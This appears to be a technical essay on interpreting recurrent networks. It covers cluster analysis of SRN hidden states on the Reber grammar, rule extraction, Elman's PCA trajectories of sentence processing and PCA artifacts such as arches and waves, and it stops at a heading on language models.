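Two beginnings of a string lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. Having the same possible next letters is not enough, as states 1 and 3 show. Both allow x or s next, but "xs" can complete a string only from state 1.

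In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) trained an SRN with three hidden units to predict the next letter, using a separate unit to code each letter. They trained it on 60,000 strings generated at random from the grammar. The two moves from each state were equally likely, so the ideal output was 0.5 for each legal letter. They counted a letter as predicted if its output unit exceeded 0.3. By this criterion the network accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings. Of 130,000 strings of random letters, it accepted only the 260 that were grammatical.

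The number of random strings makes the test look harder than it is, because most of them break the grammar early. At most two of the six possible symbols (five letters and the end marker) are legal at any point, so two thirds of the strings break the grammar at the first symbol and about 99% within the first four. The remaining 1,400 or so strings do test the later states, and the network also made correct predictions throughout several strings of around 100 letters. A network with 15 hidden units met the same criterion after only 20,000 training strings.

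### Three hidden units and fifteen

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues recorded the hidden state after each letter of a small random set of strings and clustered the vectors by Euclidean distance. Plate's warning does not apply because they clustered individual vectors, not averages. In the three-unit network, the clusters matched the states of the grammar. The cluster for state 5, for example, contained strings ending in v and strings ending in s. This grouping is good evidence of learning because Kolen's random network did not bring different letters together in this way.

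The activations published for the beginning of "txxvv" show the arrangement in more detail.

| Symbol just read | State | Hidden activations | Main predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.10 | t 0.53, p 0.38 |
| t | 1 | 0.84, 0.00, 0.28 | x 0.56, s 0.39 |
| first x | 3 | 0.74, 0.00, 0.93 | s 0.44, x 0.37 |
| second x | 2 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.99 | v 0.55, t 0.50 |

The hidden vectors for states 1 and 3 are 0.66 apart, although the network predicts the same two letters after both. The vectors for the two occurrences of x, which require different predictions, are only slightly farther apart, at 0.69. The network therefore did more than group strings by their next letter. However, some networks with three hidden units developed almost identical vectors for states 1 and 3 and could not distinguish the first x from the second.

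Each cluster also had internal structure that the grammar does not require. Within the cluster for state 5, strings ending in "vv", "ps" and "sxs" formed separate groups. Separating strings by their path does not reduce the prediction error. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues attributed the separation to the recurrent connections, which leave traces of earlier letters even without training.

The network with 15 hidden units was just as accurate, but its tree matched the grammar much less closely. Only states 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. States 1, 2 and 3 each split according to the move that had led to them. State 4 could not have split this way, because only one move leads to it. State 5, where the string has to end, was therefore the only state for which the larger network grouped different moves together.

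Someone who read the states off this tree without knowing the grammar would count nine after the start, instead of five. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues regarded the close match in the small network as the exception. They argued that three units leave too little room for several versions of the same state. How well the clusters match the states therefore depends on the size of the network as well as on what it has learned.

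### How the trees changed during training

In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland tracked how the cluster tree changed during training on 12 strings from a reduced version of the grammar. Before training, the hidden-unit patterns already clustered by the latest letter, with subdivisions for the preceding letters. After 100 passes through the strings, letters with similar successors had moved together and the subdivisions had almost disappeared. At that stage, the network gave nearly the same output for an s in the middle of a string as for an s at the end. By about 700 passes it separated the two, and the final s clustered with the final v, which is also followed by the end of the string.

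The network temporarily loses context because, early in training, the weights from the letters keep changing, and so do the hidden patterns that the context units copy. Corrections to the context weights are therefore inconsistent and cancel out. The relation between a letter and its possible successors is stable, so the network learns that first. Once each letter has a settled hidden pattern, the copied pattern reliably identifies the previous letter, and the network can learn to use it.

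The untrained and trained networks both separated strings by their paths, but most of that separation disappeared partway through training. The distinctions in the final tree are therefore not simply left over from the initial random weights.

The outputs changed in a similar order. In another experiment, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a 15-unit network on all 43 grammatical strings of three to eight letters. At 21 points in training, they compared its average outputs with the probabilities calculated from a fixed number of preceding letters, from none to six. Before training, the overall letter frequencies fit best. After 50 and 100 passes, the probabilities based on only the latest letter fit best, and later in training those based on progressively longer contexts did. Predictions from different lengths of context are strongly correlated, so the order in which they fit best is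 more informative than the exact percentages.

### Small differences that matter

Remembering the path to a state doesn't help a network predict the next letter in the full Reber grammar, but it can help if strings have a maximum length. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a 15-unit network on 21 strings of at most eight letters. Both "tssxxv" and "tsssxxv" lead to state 4, which normally allows p or v. After the longer beginning, p is impossible because the string would need at least nine letters. The network gave p and v outputs of 0.54 and 0.48 after the shorter beginning, and 0.02 and 0.97 after the longer one, so its hidden state must still have carried a trace of the extra s. On the 22 strings left out of training, it predicted a wrong letter in 10 of 165 cases and missed a possible one in another 10.

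The tree for this network grouped hidden states mainly by prediction and then by path. It also divided the final v's by path, although the network always predicted the end of the string after them with full certainty. So only some divisions by path affected the output, and the tree alone could not show which.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called such a network a *graded state machine*. Two histories lead either to the same state or to different ones in an ordinary finite-state machine, but in an SRN they can also lead to states that are nearly the same, and the small difference can carry information.

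They tested this with a dependency between distant letters. Each string began with t or p, continued with a string from a slightly simplified Reber grammar, and ended with the same letter it began with. They compared these strings to English sentences in which a clause separates a noun from its verb, as in "The dogs that chased the cat are very playful". A 15-unit network read 900,000 such strings. In the test, an answer counted as correct if the right final letter had at least 60% of the total output activity. The network was correct for 75% of the strings, wrong for 6.3% and undecided for the rest.

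The result improved to 100% when the middle part of the training strings depended slightly on the first letter. One particular move had a probability of 0.8 after an initial t, and a different one had a probability of 0.8 after an initial p. The test strings still had equal probabilities, so the middle part could not be used to predict the answer.

With equal probabilities, the correct predictions throughout the middle part are the same for both first letters, so training pushes the corresponding hidden states together and tends to erase the trace of the first letter. With unequal probabilities, information about the first letter improves some of the predictions within the middle part, so training favors preserving it.

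The effect was weaker in an earlier version of the experiment, which used longer strings and smaller differences in probability. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, report that the network failed completely when the probabilities were equal. When they were unequal, it got 66.9% of the final letters right, but its accuracy fell to chance when the middle part had seven letters.

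In the tree from the 1991 experiment, the hidden states after "tpvp" and "ppvp" were closer to each other than to other states with the same first letter. The first letter determined the final answer, but it showed up only in small differences between neighbouring states. Cutting the tree higher up to get a short list of states would therefore discard the information the network needed for that answer.

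Servan-Schreiber and colleagues saw an advantage in this arrangement, because a finite-state machine needs two complete copies of the middle part, one for each first letter, whereas an SRN can use similar states and largely the same weights for both. However, one could also describe the similar states as pairs of states in an ordinary machine. To show that the similarity helps, researchers would have to train the network on a middle part only after t and find that it could process the same part after p. The experiment did not test this, because every middle part could occur after both letters.

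### When clusters amount to a machine

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues concluded that the three-unit network behaved, to a close approximation, like the finite-state machine for the grammar. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a chapter on recurrent networks, gives precise conditions for such a claim. One must assign each state $q$ of the machine a region $X_q$ of the network's state space, with no overlap between regions. The network has to start in the right region and give the right output everywhere in each region. For every letter $k$, it must also satisfy

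$$f_k(X_q)\subseteq X_{\delta(q,k)},$$

where $f_k$ is the change in hidden state when the network reads $k$, and $\delta(q,k)$ is the machine's next state. Every point in a region must move to the correct next region, including points that no test string has reached. If the conditions hold, the network is correct for strings of any length.

A dendrogram shows that the recorded states lie close together, but not that they stay together when the network reads more letters, so it does not test the condition on movement. A network also does not need one compact cluster per state, since a region can consist of several separate pieces. The 15-unit network could therefore be a perfect recogniser even though its tree did not match the grammar. According to the chapter, Casey proved in 1996 that a network must have separate regions of this kind if it performs a finite-state computation robustly.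 Reliable behaviour is therefore evidence for such regions, even if a cluster analysis does not reveal them.

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, argued that extracting machines from clusters can go wrong because nearby hidden states do not always stay close. One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result. Suppose an observer divides the range into thirds and calls them A, B and C:

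| Step | First number | Region | Second number | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | A | 0.32 | A |
| 1 | 0.60 | B | 0.64 | B |
| 2 | 0.20 | A | 0.28 | A |
| 3 | 0.40 | B | 0.56 | B |
| 4 | 0.80 | C | 0.12 | A |

The rule is deterministic, but an observer who sees only the letters would conclude that B sometimes leads to C and sometimes to A. Smaller regions only delay the problem, because the distance between two nearby numbers doubles at each step. The rules $x/3$ and $x/3+2/3$, which illustrated the clusters in untrained networks, instead bring nearby states closer together.

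Kolen showed the same behaviour in a network with three state units. A thousand starting states within a radius of 0.01 first gave different outputs at the seventh step, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole range of states that the network visits. But this network received no input letters, and Kolen did not present it as trained on a grammar. The result proves that clusters can mislead, but not that they did so in the SRNs trained on Reber strings. If small differences had grown like this in the three-unit SRN trained on those strings, it would probably have failed on the very long ones.

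Kolen also argues that how an observer divides the space can determine what kind of machine seems to be at work. Suppose a point moves in a circle at constant speed and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left (l) or the right (r). The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, whose lengths differ by at most one. The runs from points with different speeds together form a context-free language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because doing so requires counting without limit. With three regions instead of two, the same points produce a more complex, context-sensitive language.

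This result depends on the pooling. At a single speed the observer records at most three different pairs of runs, or seven different triples with three regions, and a finite-state grammar can describe any sequence of these. A trained network has one fixed set of weights, so it is more like a single point than a collection of points. The example therefore does not show that dividing one network's state space differently would change the class of language. But a different division can change the number of states and the moves between them, as the nine clusters of the 15-unit network illustrate.

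### Extracted machines

Some researchers responded to such problems by changing the network. Das and Mozer accepted that a network's continuous states are a poor match for a finite-state machine, so they added a clustering step to the training, assuming that each state is one of a finite set of true states, shifted slightly by noise. Zeng and colleagues replaced the continuous activations with a step function. Kolen objected that the states in such a network fall into clusters because no other values are possible. Both designs may be good ways to learn an automaton, but they provide little evidence about whether an ordinary SRN forms one.

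Better evidence comes from networks that still work on strings much longer than those in training, because growing differences would cause errors on such strings. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* describes networks that were trained only on short strings and often classified every test string of length up to 1,000 correctly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested how reliably one can extract a machine, using the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven small finite-state languages. They found that extraction was stable and that the rules were sometimes more accurate than the networks. That is useful to an engineer who wants a correct automaton, but it makes the rules a worse description of the network, because a faithful copy would make the same mistakes. Kolen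 drew a similar distinction, saying that how the network works doesn't matter if one plans to discard it after extraction. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found that extraction became less accurate for most types of network as the grammars became more complex.

The approach is still in use. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one family of extraction methods relies on the hypothesis that hidden states with similar meanings cluster together. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) clusters hidden states to build machines that turn one string into another, and presents its good results as support for the idea that recurrent networks organise their states much like finite automata.

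### A test on 1,950 networks

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, tested the clustering hypothesis directly. They trained several types of recurrent network, including SRNs and LSTMs, on 59 regular languages (which a finite-state machine can recognise) and 15 context-free ones. They analysed 1,950 networks with at least 80% accuracy, 1,350 of them trained on regular languages. As each network read new strings, they recorded every hidden vector with the true state of the language's automaton at that point.

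They then clustered the vectors and measured how mixed each cluster was. A cluster's ambiguity is the entropy of the distribution of states among its vectors. The formula is the one Heap and colleagues used for latents, except that the base of the logarithm is the number of states. Ambiguity is 0 if all the vectors belong to one state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all states. With four states, a cluster that is 90% one state and 10% another has an ambiguity of 0.23. The score for a whole clustering is the average ambiguity of its clusters, weighted by size. Muškardin and colleagues called a clustering perfect if its score was exactly zero.

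The table gives the percentage of networks with a perfect result. The k-means method divides the vectors into a preset number of clusters. Logistic regression learns from the true states, so it is not a clustering method, but it shows whether flat boundaries could separate those states. A context-free language requires a machine with a stack, a memory that can grow without limit. Muškardin and colleagues defined the true state for these languages in three ways, with and without information about the stack, so the table gives ranges.

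| Method | Regular | Context-free |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91% | 5–7% |
| k-means, one cluster per state | 4% | 0–2% |
| k-means, eight clusters per state | 58% | 2–3% |
| Mean shift, finest setting | 99% | 11–43% |

For regular languages, the results support a weak version of the hypothesis. Clusters often correspond to states, but usually only if each state can have several clusters. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues saw this in their 15-unit network. The 99% for mean shift, which finds dense regions and chooses the number of clusters itself, is much less impressive than it looks, because the method produced up to about 1,500 clusters from roughly 2,500 vectors, and tiny clusters can easily contain vectors from only one state.

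A perfect score is also a strict requirement, since a single misplaced vector rules it out. The average ambiguity is less strict but shows the same pattern. For k-means with eight clusters per state, it was 0.018 for regular languages and between 0.23 and 0.25 for context-free ones.

Among networks trained on regular languages, the more accurate ones tended to have less ambiguous clusters, with a correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and ambiguity. This suggests that training produced much of the structure, because the clusters that random weights create from recent inputs do not depend on learning the language. For context-free languages the correlation was near zero (−0.01), but all of those networks were more than 80% accurate, and such a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect.

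A network can learn a context-free language even if its activations cluster poorly. To recognise strings of any number of a's followed by the same number of b's, it needs a different state for every possible count, so no finite set of clusters is enough. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes how networks can process such languages using the movement of their activations in state space, instead of a fixed region for each state.

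Muškardin and colleagues expect clustering to be even less reliable for natural language, but they could not test this because there is no complete automaton to compare the clusters with. Their doubts do not apply to Elman's two- and three-word sentences, since a finite-state machine can generate all of them.

### How separate states merge

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, help to explain why larger networks keep several versions of one state. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on sequences of at most ten zeros and ones. After each digit, the network had to report whether the number of ones so far was odd, which a machine with two states can do.

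Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data, counting two sequences as the same state when their hidden vectors coincided. The automaton started with few states, then grew into a tree with a separate state for each training sequence, at which point the network had in effect memorised the answers. States then began to merge until the automaton was finite, and the network suddenly became correct on much longer sequences, tested up to a length of 10,000.

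Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging of hidden vectors by the fact that similar vectors produce similar outputs. If two sequences require the same answers for every continuation, and the network already answers correctly after one of them, moving the other's vector towards the first reduces the error. Once the two vectors coincide, the network treats the sequences identically whatever follows, even at lengths absent from its training data. In their analysis, vectors merge this way only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. All 103,460 pairs that merged in their experiment required the same answers for every continuation, which is the condition for belonging to the same state of a grammar.

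Many pairs that could have merged did not. Short sequences in particular kept their own vectors. The final automaton had far more than two states, although a standard procedure for removing redundant states reduced it to two. The extra clusters in the 15-unit SRN could have a similar cause. Training brings states together where this reduces the error, and once the predictions are correct, merging the remaining states no longer reduces it.

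Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results for tasks based on randomly generated automata, but not for a small transformer trained on subtraction with remainders. The number of distinct states in the transformer's hidden layer showed no clear pattern of merging. Merging appeared instead in its attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the input draws on the others.

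## Elman's sentences as paths through state space

Researchers studying finite-state grammars try to identify which of a network's hidden states count as the same. In his 1991 experiment, Elman studied the order in which a network passes through its states. He used three sentences to explain why order matters: "The boy broke the window", "The rock broke the window" and "The window broke". A tree of words, which has one place per word, can show that "boy", "rock" and "window" are nouns. It can't show that "window" is the subject only in the last sentence, or that the subjects play different roles (the boy acts, the rock is the instrument and the window is what breaks). A tree of tokens, which has one place for each occurrence of a word, can separate subjects from objects, but it doesn't show which state leads to which.

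Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that a thinking system must represent how its active concepts combine, as well as which ones are active, and critics of neural networks doubted that the networks could do this. Elman responded to this philosophical dispute by using PCA to follow sentences through the hidden layer. He had already used this method in a 1989 technical report, *Representation and Structure in Connectionist Models*.

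### A grammar with relative clauses

The network read sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Every verb agrees with its subject in number. "Chase" and "feed" need an object, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" cannot. Any noun except a name can have a relative clause, which can contain nouns with relative clauses of their own. These clauses complicate the rules for agreement and objects. In the example, "feed" must agree with "boys" although "Mary" is closer, and no noun follows "chases" because its object, "boys", has already appeared.

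The codes for words were again local, so nothing in them connected "boy" with "boys" or "chase" with "chases". Elman gives the vocabulary as 23 items, but the printed grammar has 24: ten nouns including the names, twelve verb forms, "who" and the full stop. The words reached the 70 hidden units through an extra layer of ten units, and a similar layer connected the hidden units to the output.

In pilot runs, the network failed to learn when it received the full mixture of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences.

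| Phase | Sentences with relative clauses | Mean length, with the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3.46 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.92 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.38 |
| 4 | 75% | 6.02 |

Elman then tested the network on a new set of sentences like those of the last phase. The mean cosine between its outputs and the true probabilities of the next word was 0.852, with a standard deviation of 0.259. But the network must have already seen nearly all the simple sentences in the test, because the grammar allows only 440 different ones (ten subjects, each with 44 ways to go on) and the network had read 10,000 simple sentences in the first phase alone.

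The predictions for longer sentences are better evidence of what the network had learned. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a main verb that agreed with "boys", and it did not predict an object for "chases". Its hidden state must therefore have held the number of the first noun. A plot of the hidden states can show how the network held this information.

### Singular and plural subjects

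To draw a path, Elman took the hidden state $h_t$ after each word and calculated its position on a principal component,

$$c_k(t)=v_k\cdot(h_t-\bar h),$$

where $v_k$ is the direction of component $k$ and $\bar h$ is the mean state.

To study subject-verb agreement, Elman compared two sentences that were not in the training data, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Along the second principal component, their paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart through "who boys chase" and came together at the main verb. After that verb, the subject's number makes no difference to any prediction. In the simple sentences "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the paths were apart only at the first word.

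This pattern is unlikely to come from the untrained architecture. The same three words follow the first noun in both long sentences, so any gap between the paths just before the main verb is left over from that noun. If the initial weights lay between −0.3 and 0.3, as in NETtalk, each shared word would shrink the gap in an untrained network with 70 hidden units to about 36% of its length, leaving only about 5% after three words. In Elman's plot the gap lasted until the main verb. The paths also converged at that point, although the inputs were different words, "chases" and "chase", which would push the states of an untrained network apart.

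It is less clear that component 2 represents number. The only nouns in the sentences Elman plotted are "boy" and "boys", which the network receives as two words with unrelated codes. The plot is therefore also compatible with a direction that separates only this pair. If component 2 represents number, "girl", "cat" and "dog" should lie on the same side as "boy", and their plurals on the other. Elman wrote that he chose the sentences to minimize differences in vocabulary. This is a reasonable way to isolate grammar, but it leaves out the comparison needed to show that the component represents number.

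### Verbs and their objects

The next plot shows "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy" in the plane of components 1 and 3. The subject nouns are in the upper right and the object nouns are below them. The three verbs lie apart from each other, and Elman interpreted them as systematically displaced according to whether the verb takes an object. He added that component 4, which he did not plot, separates nouns from verbs regardless of their role.

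The positions of the nouns directly address the problem of the broken window, since the same word has different states as subject and as object. Any SRN, trained or not, would show some such difference, because one "boy" follows a full stop and the other follows a verb. In the trained network, the difference also corresponds to what can come next, which is a verb or "who" after the subject and a full stop or "who" after the object.

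The verbs are weaker evidence. The published plot shows only one verb from each class, and three different words will almost always occupy three different places, whether or not the network groups verbs by class. Plotting all six singular verbs, two from each class, would have tested this. Six items can form three pairs in 15 ways, so if "walks" paired with "lives", "sees" with "hears" and "chases" with "feeds", the chance of a coincidence would be one in 15. The plural verbs would provide a second test. The network's predictions depended on the class of the verb, which suggests that it would have passed.

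### Clauses inside clauses

The best-known of these plots uses components 1 and 11 to follow four sentences:

- "boy chases boy"
- "boy chases boy who chases boy"
- "boy who chases boy chases boy"
- "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy"

Only the first sentence was in the training data. Its path starts at the lower left with the subject, moves up and further left to the verb, and ends near the upper middle with the object. In the next two sentences, the main clause follows much the same path, and the relative clause repeats it further left and slightly lower. The last sentence has a second relative clause, which repeats the path again, displaced further. Elman concluded that this displacement systematically encodes how deeply a clause is embedded. This result comes closest to answering Fodor and Pylyshyn, because similar clauses have similar paths and the position of a path indicates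 where its clause belongs.

Part of this would appear without training. An untrained network that reads the same words from two different states produces a shifted copy of the earlier path, and the shift shrinks with each word, as with the tokens of "boy" and "girl". Elman's relative clauses reuse the words of the main clause. With the weights assumed above, "chases" in the relative clause would be displaced from "chases" in the main clause by about 36% of the distance between the states after "boy" and "who". At the following "boy", the displacement would be about 13%.

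The second relative clause is harder to explain this way. At its verb, the latest four words are "chases boy who chases", the same as at the verb of the first relative clause. An untrained network would have reduced the earlier difference to less than 2%, and the two clauses would nearly coincide. In Elman's plot they were distinct, so the trained network must have had a longer memory.

Elman was surprised by this because the network does not need to tell these two clauses apart. Both modify an object, and no earlier subject still lacks a verb. He attributed the distinction to a general tendency of these networks to keep traces of context. But relative clauses can also modify a subject, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", and there the network has to keep track of each noun that still lacks a verb. Because the network uses the same weights for both kinds of sentence, training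 on subject clauses could have produced a memory for depth that also appears in object clauses, where it is not needed.

In every example except "boy who chases boy chases boy", deeper clauses come later, so a component that simply drifted as the sentence went on would look like a code for depth. In that sentence, the main verb comes after the relative clause, yet its path has the same form as the main clause's path in the simple sentence, which is difficult to explain by drift.

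After about three levels of embedding, the pattern degraded. Predictions suffered more in sentences with clauses in the middle, where the network must return to an unfinished clause, than in sentences that only add clauses at the end. Elman considered gradual limits of this kind realistic, since people also have trouble with "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away". He attributed the degradation to the number of hidden units and the limited precision of their activations. The training data may also have contributed, because the network had little practice at the depths where it began to fail. No training sentence had more than 16 words, including the full stop, and under the grammar a sentence of that length can nest relative clauses at most four deep.

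### Grammar as movement

These paths led Elman to compare words to the numbers of a combination lock. Each number moves the lock from one state to another, and its effect depends on what came before. In *Language as a dynamical system*, he also described the lexicon as regions of state space, and grammar as the dynamics that allow movement between some regions and make other movements difficult.

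The plots show where the network goes when it reads a grammatical sentence, and that the effect of "boy" depends on where it appears in the sentence, but they do not show that any movement is difficult. The experimenter supplies the words, and the network's state changes whatever the next word is. It would change after "boys chases" as well as after "boys chase". In the 1991 experiment, the grammatical constraint appears in the network's predictions, which give "chases" a low activation after "boys". To find the constraint in the movement itself, one could plot ungrammatical sentences and see whether their paths leave the regions that grammatical ones use, or shift a hidden state slightly and see whether it returns to its usual path. Elman published neither test.

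### Seventy components to choose from

Elman wrote that component 2's role in marking number was "apparent" from examining the paths along various dimensions. He therefore chose it after looking at the paths. There were 70 components to choose from, and some might have kept the two sentences apart by chance.

Say that a component passes if one path stays above the other for $k$ successive words. Assume that at each word either path is equally likely to be the higher one, and that the order at one word is independent of the order at the others. The first word sets the order, and each of the remaining $k-1$ words agrees with it with probability 1/2. The expected number of components that pass is

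$$70\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k-1}.$$

Elman's long sentences have four words before the main verb, which gives 8.75 components.

The independence assumption is unrealistic for an SRN because each hidden state depends on the previous one. If the order persists from one word to the next with probability $s$, the expected number becomes $70\,s^{k-1}$. The last column of the table uses $s = 0.8$ as an illustration.

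| Words in the same order | Independent words | Order persists with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 35.8 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.4 |

(These averages don't require the components to be independent of each other. The probability that at least one passes would.)

The simple sentences, with one word before the verb, provide no test, because every component on which the two nouns differ would pass. But the calculation leaves out two features of Elman's finding. The paths had to converge at the main verb, and if one component in five did that by chance, the expected 8.8 would fall to about 1.8. His component also ranked early, at second. Of the first two components, only 0.25 would be expected to pass the four-word test by chance if the words were independent, and about one if the order persisted from each word to the next with probability 0.8. Coincidence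 therefore remains possible, though the early rank makes it less likely.

Testing more nouns would have helped most. If all four pairs, from "boy" and "boys" to "dog" and "dogs", had to keep the same order over four words, with the singulars on the same side, the expected number of accidental passes would drop from 8.75 to 0.002 for independent words, and from 35.8 to 0.6 with persistence. Alternatively, one could choose the component using some sentences and test it on others. One could also skip PCA, take the difference between the mean states for singular and plural subjects, and test that direction on nouns not used to compute it.

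Elman could have plotted the embedded clauses in any of 2,415 planes, one for each pair of the 70 components. He used components 1 and 11, a pair that a researcher wouldn't pick in advance. There is no simple way to calculate how many of these planes would show a displaced copy of a clause, because the answer depends on how close a resemblance must be to count. Elman reported that he found the pattern in all sentences with the same grammatical form, which is better support than four examples. If those sentences included other nouns and verbs, this would also answer the objection that the clauses look alike because they contain the same words. But he didn't report how many sentences there were or how closely the patterns matched.

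### What component 11 can carry

Elman plotted the eigenvalues of all 70 components but did not state component 11's share of the variance. That share is at most one eleventh, or 9.1%, because each of the ten components before it accounts for at least as much. It could reach 9.1% only if the first eleven components had equal variance and the other 59 had none.

A component with a small share of the variance can still be important to the network, but plotting it shows less of how the states vary. The plane of components 1 and 11 omits components 2 to 10, and the states vary at least as much along each of these as along component 11. Two clauses that look nearly identical in the plane could therefore differ considerably along the omitted components. Elman reminded readers that they were seeing two dimensions out of 70, and that the distinction between nouns and verbs was clear along others.

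Small components are also less stable, because their variances are often similar. When two components have nearly equal variances, a slightly different set of sentences can rotate their axes within the plane they span. If the variances are exactly equal, PCA's choice of perpendicular axes in that plane is arbitrary. "Component 11" may therefore not be the same direction in a second sample, let alone in a second network.

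The claim about depth depends more on component 1, the plot's horizontal axis, than on component 11, because the relative clauses moved mostly to the left. Component 11 contributes the small downward shift and much of the vertical distance between nouns and verbs within a clause. Plotting depth against component 1 alone for many sentences would therefore have tested the main point without the need to pick a second axis.

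Component 1 raises a different difficulty, because Elman interpreted it differently in two plots. In the plot of verbs and objects, he took a position along it, together with component 3, as information about a word's role or a verb's objects. In the later plot, the same axis indicates depth. One component can contribute to several distinctions, but then a position on it has no single meaning, and someone who saw only part of the space could mistake a change in depth for a change of verb class.

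Elman called the results preliminary. He had not measured the network's memory capacity and had done only limited tests of whether it generalised. He wanted to know, for instance, whether it could extend what it had learned to kinds of noun phrase absent from its training. The grammar covered a small part of English syntax and did not include meaning. He also noted that a network's solution need not be the one that people use.

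### Arches and waves

PCA can also create shapes of its own. The simplest example is a path of four points, in which every step has length 1 and goes in a new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones: (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). Nothing about this path singles out its middle. PCA gives these coordinates:

| Point | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 0.35 |
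| Second | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Third | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Fourth | −0.85 | 0.35 |

The first component accounts for 68% of the variance and the second for 20%. Plotted against each other, they form an arch, with the two ends on one side and the middle on the other. In the full space each step takes the path further from its start, although the arch can look like a process that leaves a region and later comes back.

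The arch appears because points that are close in time are also close in space. The direction of greatest variance then runs from the beginning of the path to its end. The next component must be uncorrelated with the first, so it follows the slowest remaining pattern, which separates the middle of the path from both ends. Later components change sign increasingly often along the path.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for random walks, in which every step is independent of the others. For a long walk of $n$ steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position on component $k$ at time $t$ is proportional to

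$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

and the component's share of the variance is $6/(\pi^2k^2)$. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. The arch follows from a school formula. If $x=\cos\theta$ is the first component, the second is proportional to $\cos2\theta=2x^2-1$, which is a parabola. The third is proportional to $4x^3-3x$, an S-shaped curve. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

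A random walk is neither simple nor two-dimensional, but its first two principal components can capture three quarters of the variance and plot as a smooth curve, so a researcher who saw the plot might well conclude that the process was both. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of how a network's weights change during training, and found that those of a large image classifier strongly resembled the plots of random walks.

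The effect weakens when something pulls the path back towards a centre. If each step begins by moving the path a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back to the centre, the path behaves like a free random walk for only about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps. In walks of 1,000 steps, the curves were almost perfect for $\alpha=0.0001$ and unrecognisable for $\alpha=0.1$.

### Phantom waves in neural recordings

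Neuroscientists face the same problem, because brain signals usually change smoothly. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss M. Shinn's demonstration that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same form but are shifted in time. They stress that very different data sets can have the same principal components, so a wave-like component is not enough to identify the process that produced it.

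*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* derives the effect of time shifts. Suppose every neuron $i$ responds with the same bump of activity $z(t)$, scaled by $a_i$ and shifted by a small time $\tau_i$ because the recordings come from different sessions. Then

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

Without the shifts, a single component would describe the whole population. The shifts add a component shaped like the slope of the bump, which is positive as the bump rises and negative as it falls. This component comes from imperfect alignment, although it looks like a second, oscillating signal.

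A related dispute concerns jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotation. Researchers who found rotating paths in brain recordings shuffled the data to see whether the rotations would disappear. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* recounts how others then found that these shuffles could not tell trivial rotations from meaningful ones, and proposed stricter versions that preserve more of the data's structure. A control that destroys too much of that structure is easy to pass, which is also true for Elman's paths. Scrambling the activations of each hidden unit would remove any trace of a sentence, and an untrained network reading the same sentences would be a more demanding comparison.

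### Which of Elman's findings this could affect

Elman's plots are unlikely to show artificial waves. The proof for random walks applies when researchers calculate the axes from the same path they plot. Elman calculated his axes from the states for the whole training set, about 60,000 if he used the sentences of the last phase, so any one sentence had almost no influence on them. His network also read a new word at every step, which changed the hidden state abruptly. In the untrained network described above, about 36% of a difference in the hidden state remains after each step, so $\alpha$ is about 0.64 and the state behaves like a free random walk for only about one step. Training lengthened the network's memory, at least for grammatical number, but a sentence of a few words leaves little time for a slow wave to develop.

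A wave that depended only on position in the sentence also would not explain the gap between the paths for singular and plural subjects. The two sentences have the same length, so such a wave would shift both paths equally.

The shape of a clause's path is less informative. "Boy chases boy" has three points, and any three points that are not on a line form a bend, so the bend itself needs no grammatical explanation. Elman's evidence is the bend's repetition and the position of the copies. Of the findings, the code for depth is the easiest to confuse with a slow drift in the hidden state, since deeper clauses usually come later. The sentence with a relative clause in the middle is the best available check on this. A regression of component 1 on both depth and word position, over many sentences, would properly separate their effects.

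### Curves in language models

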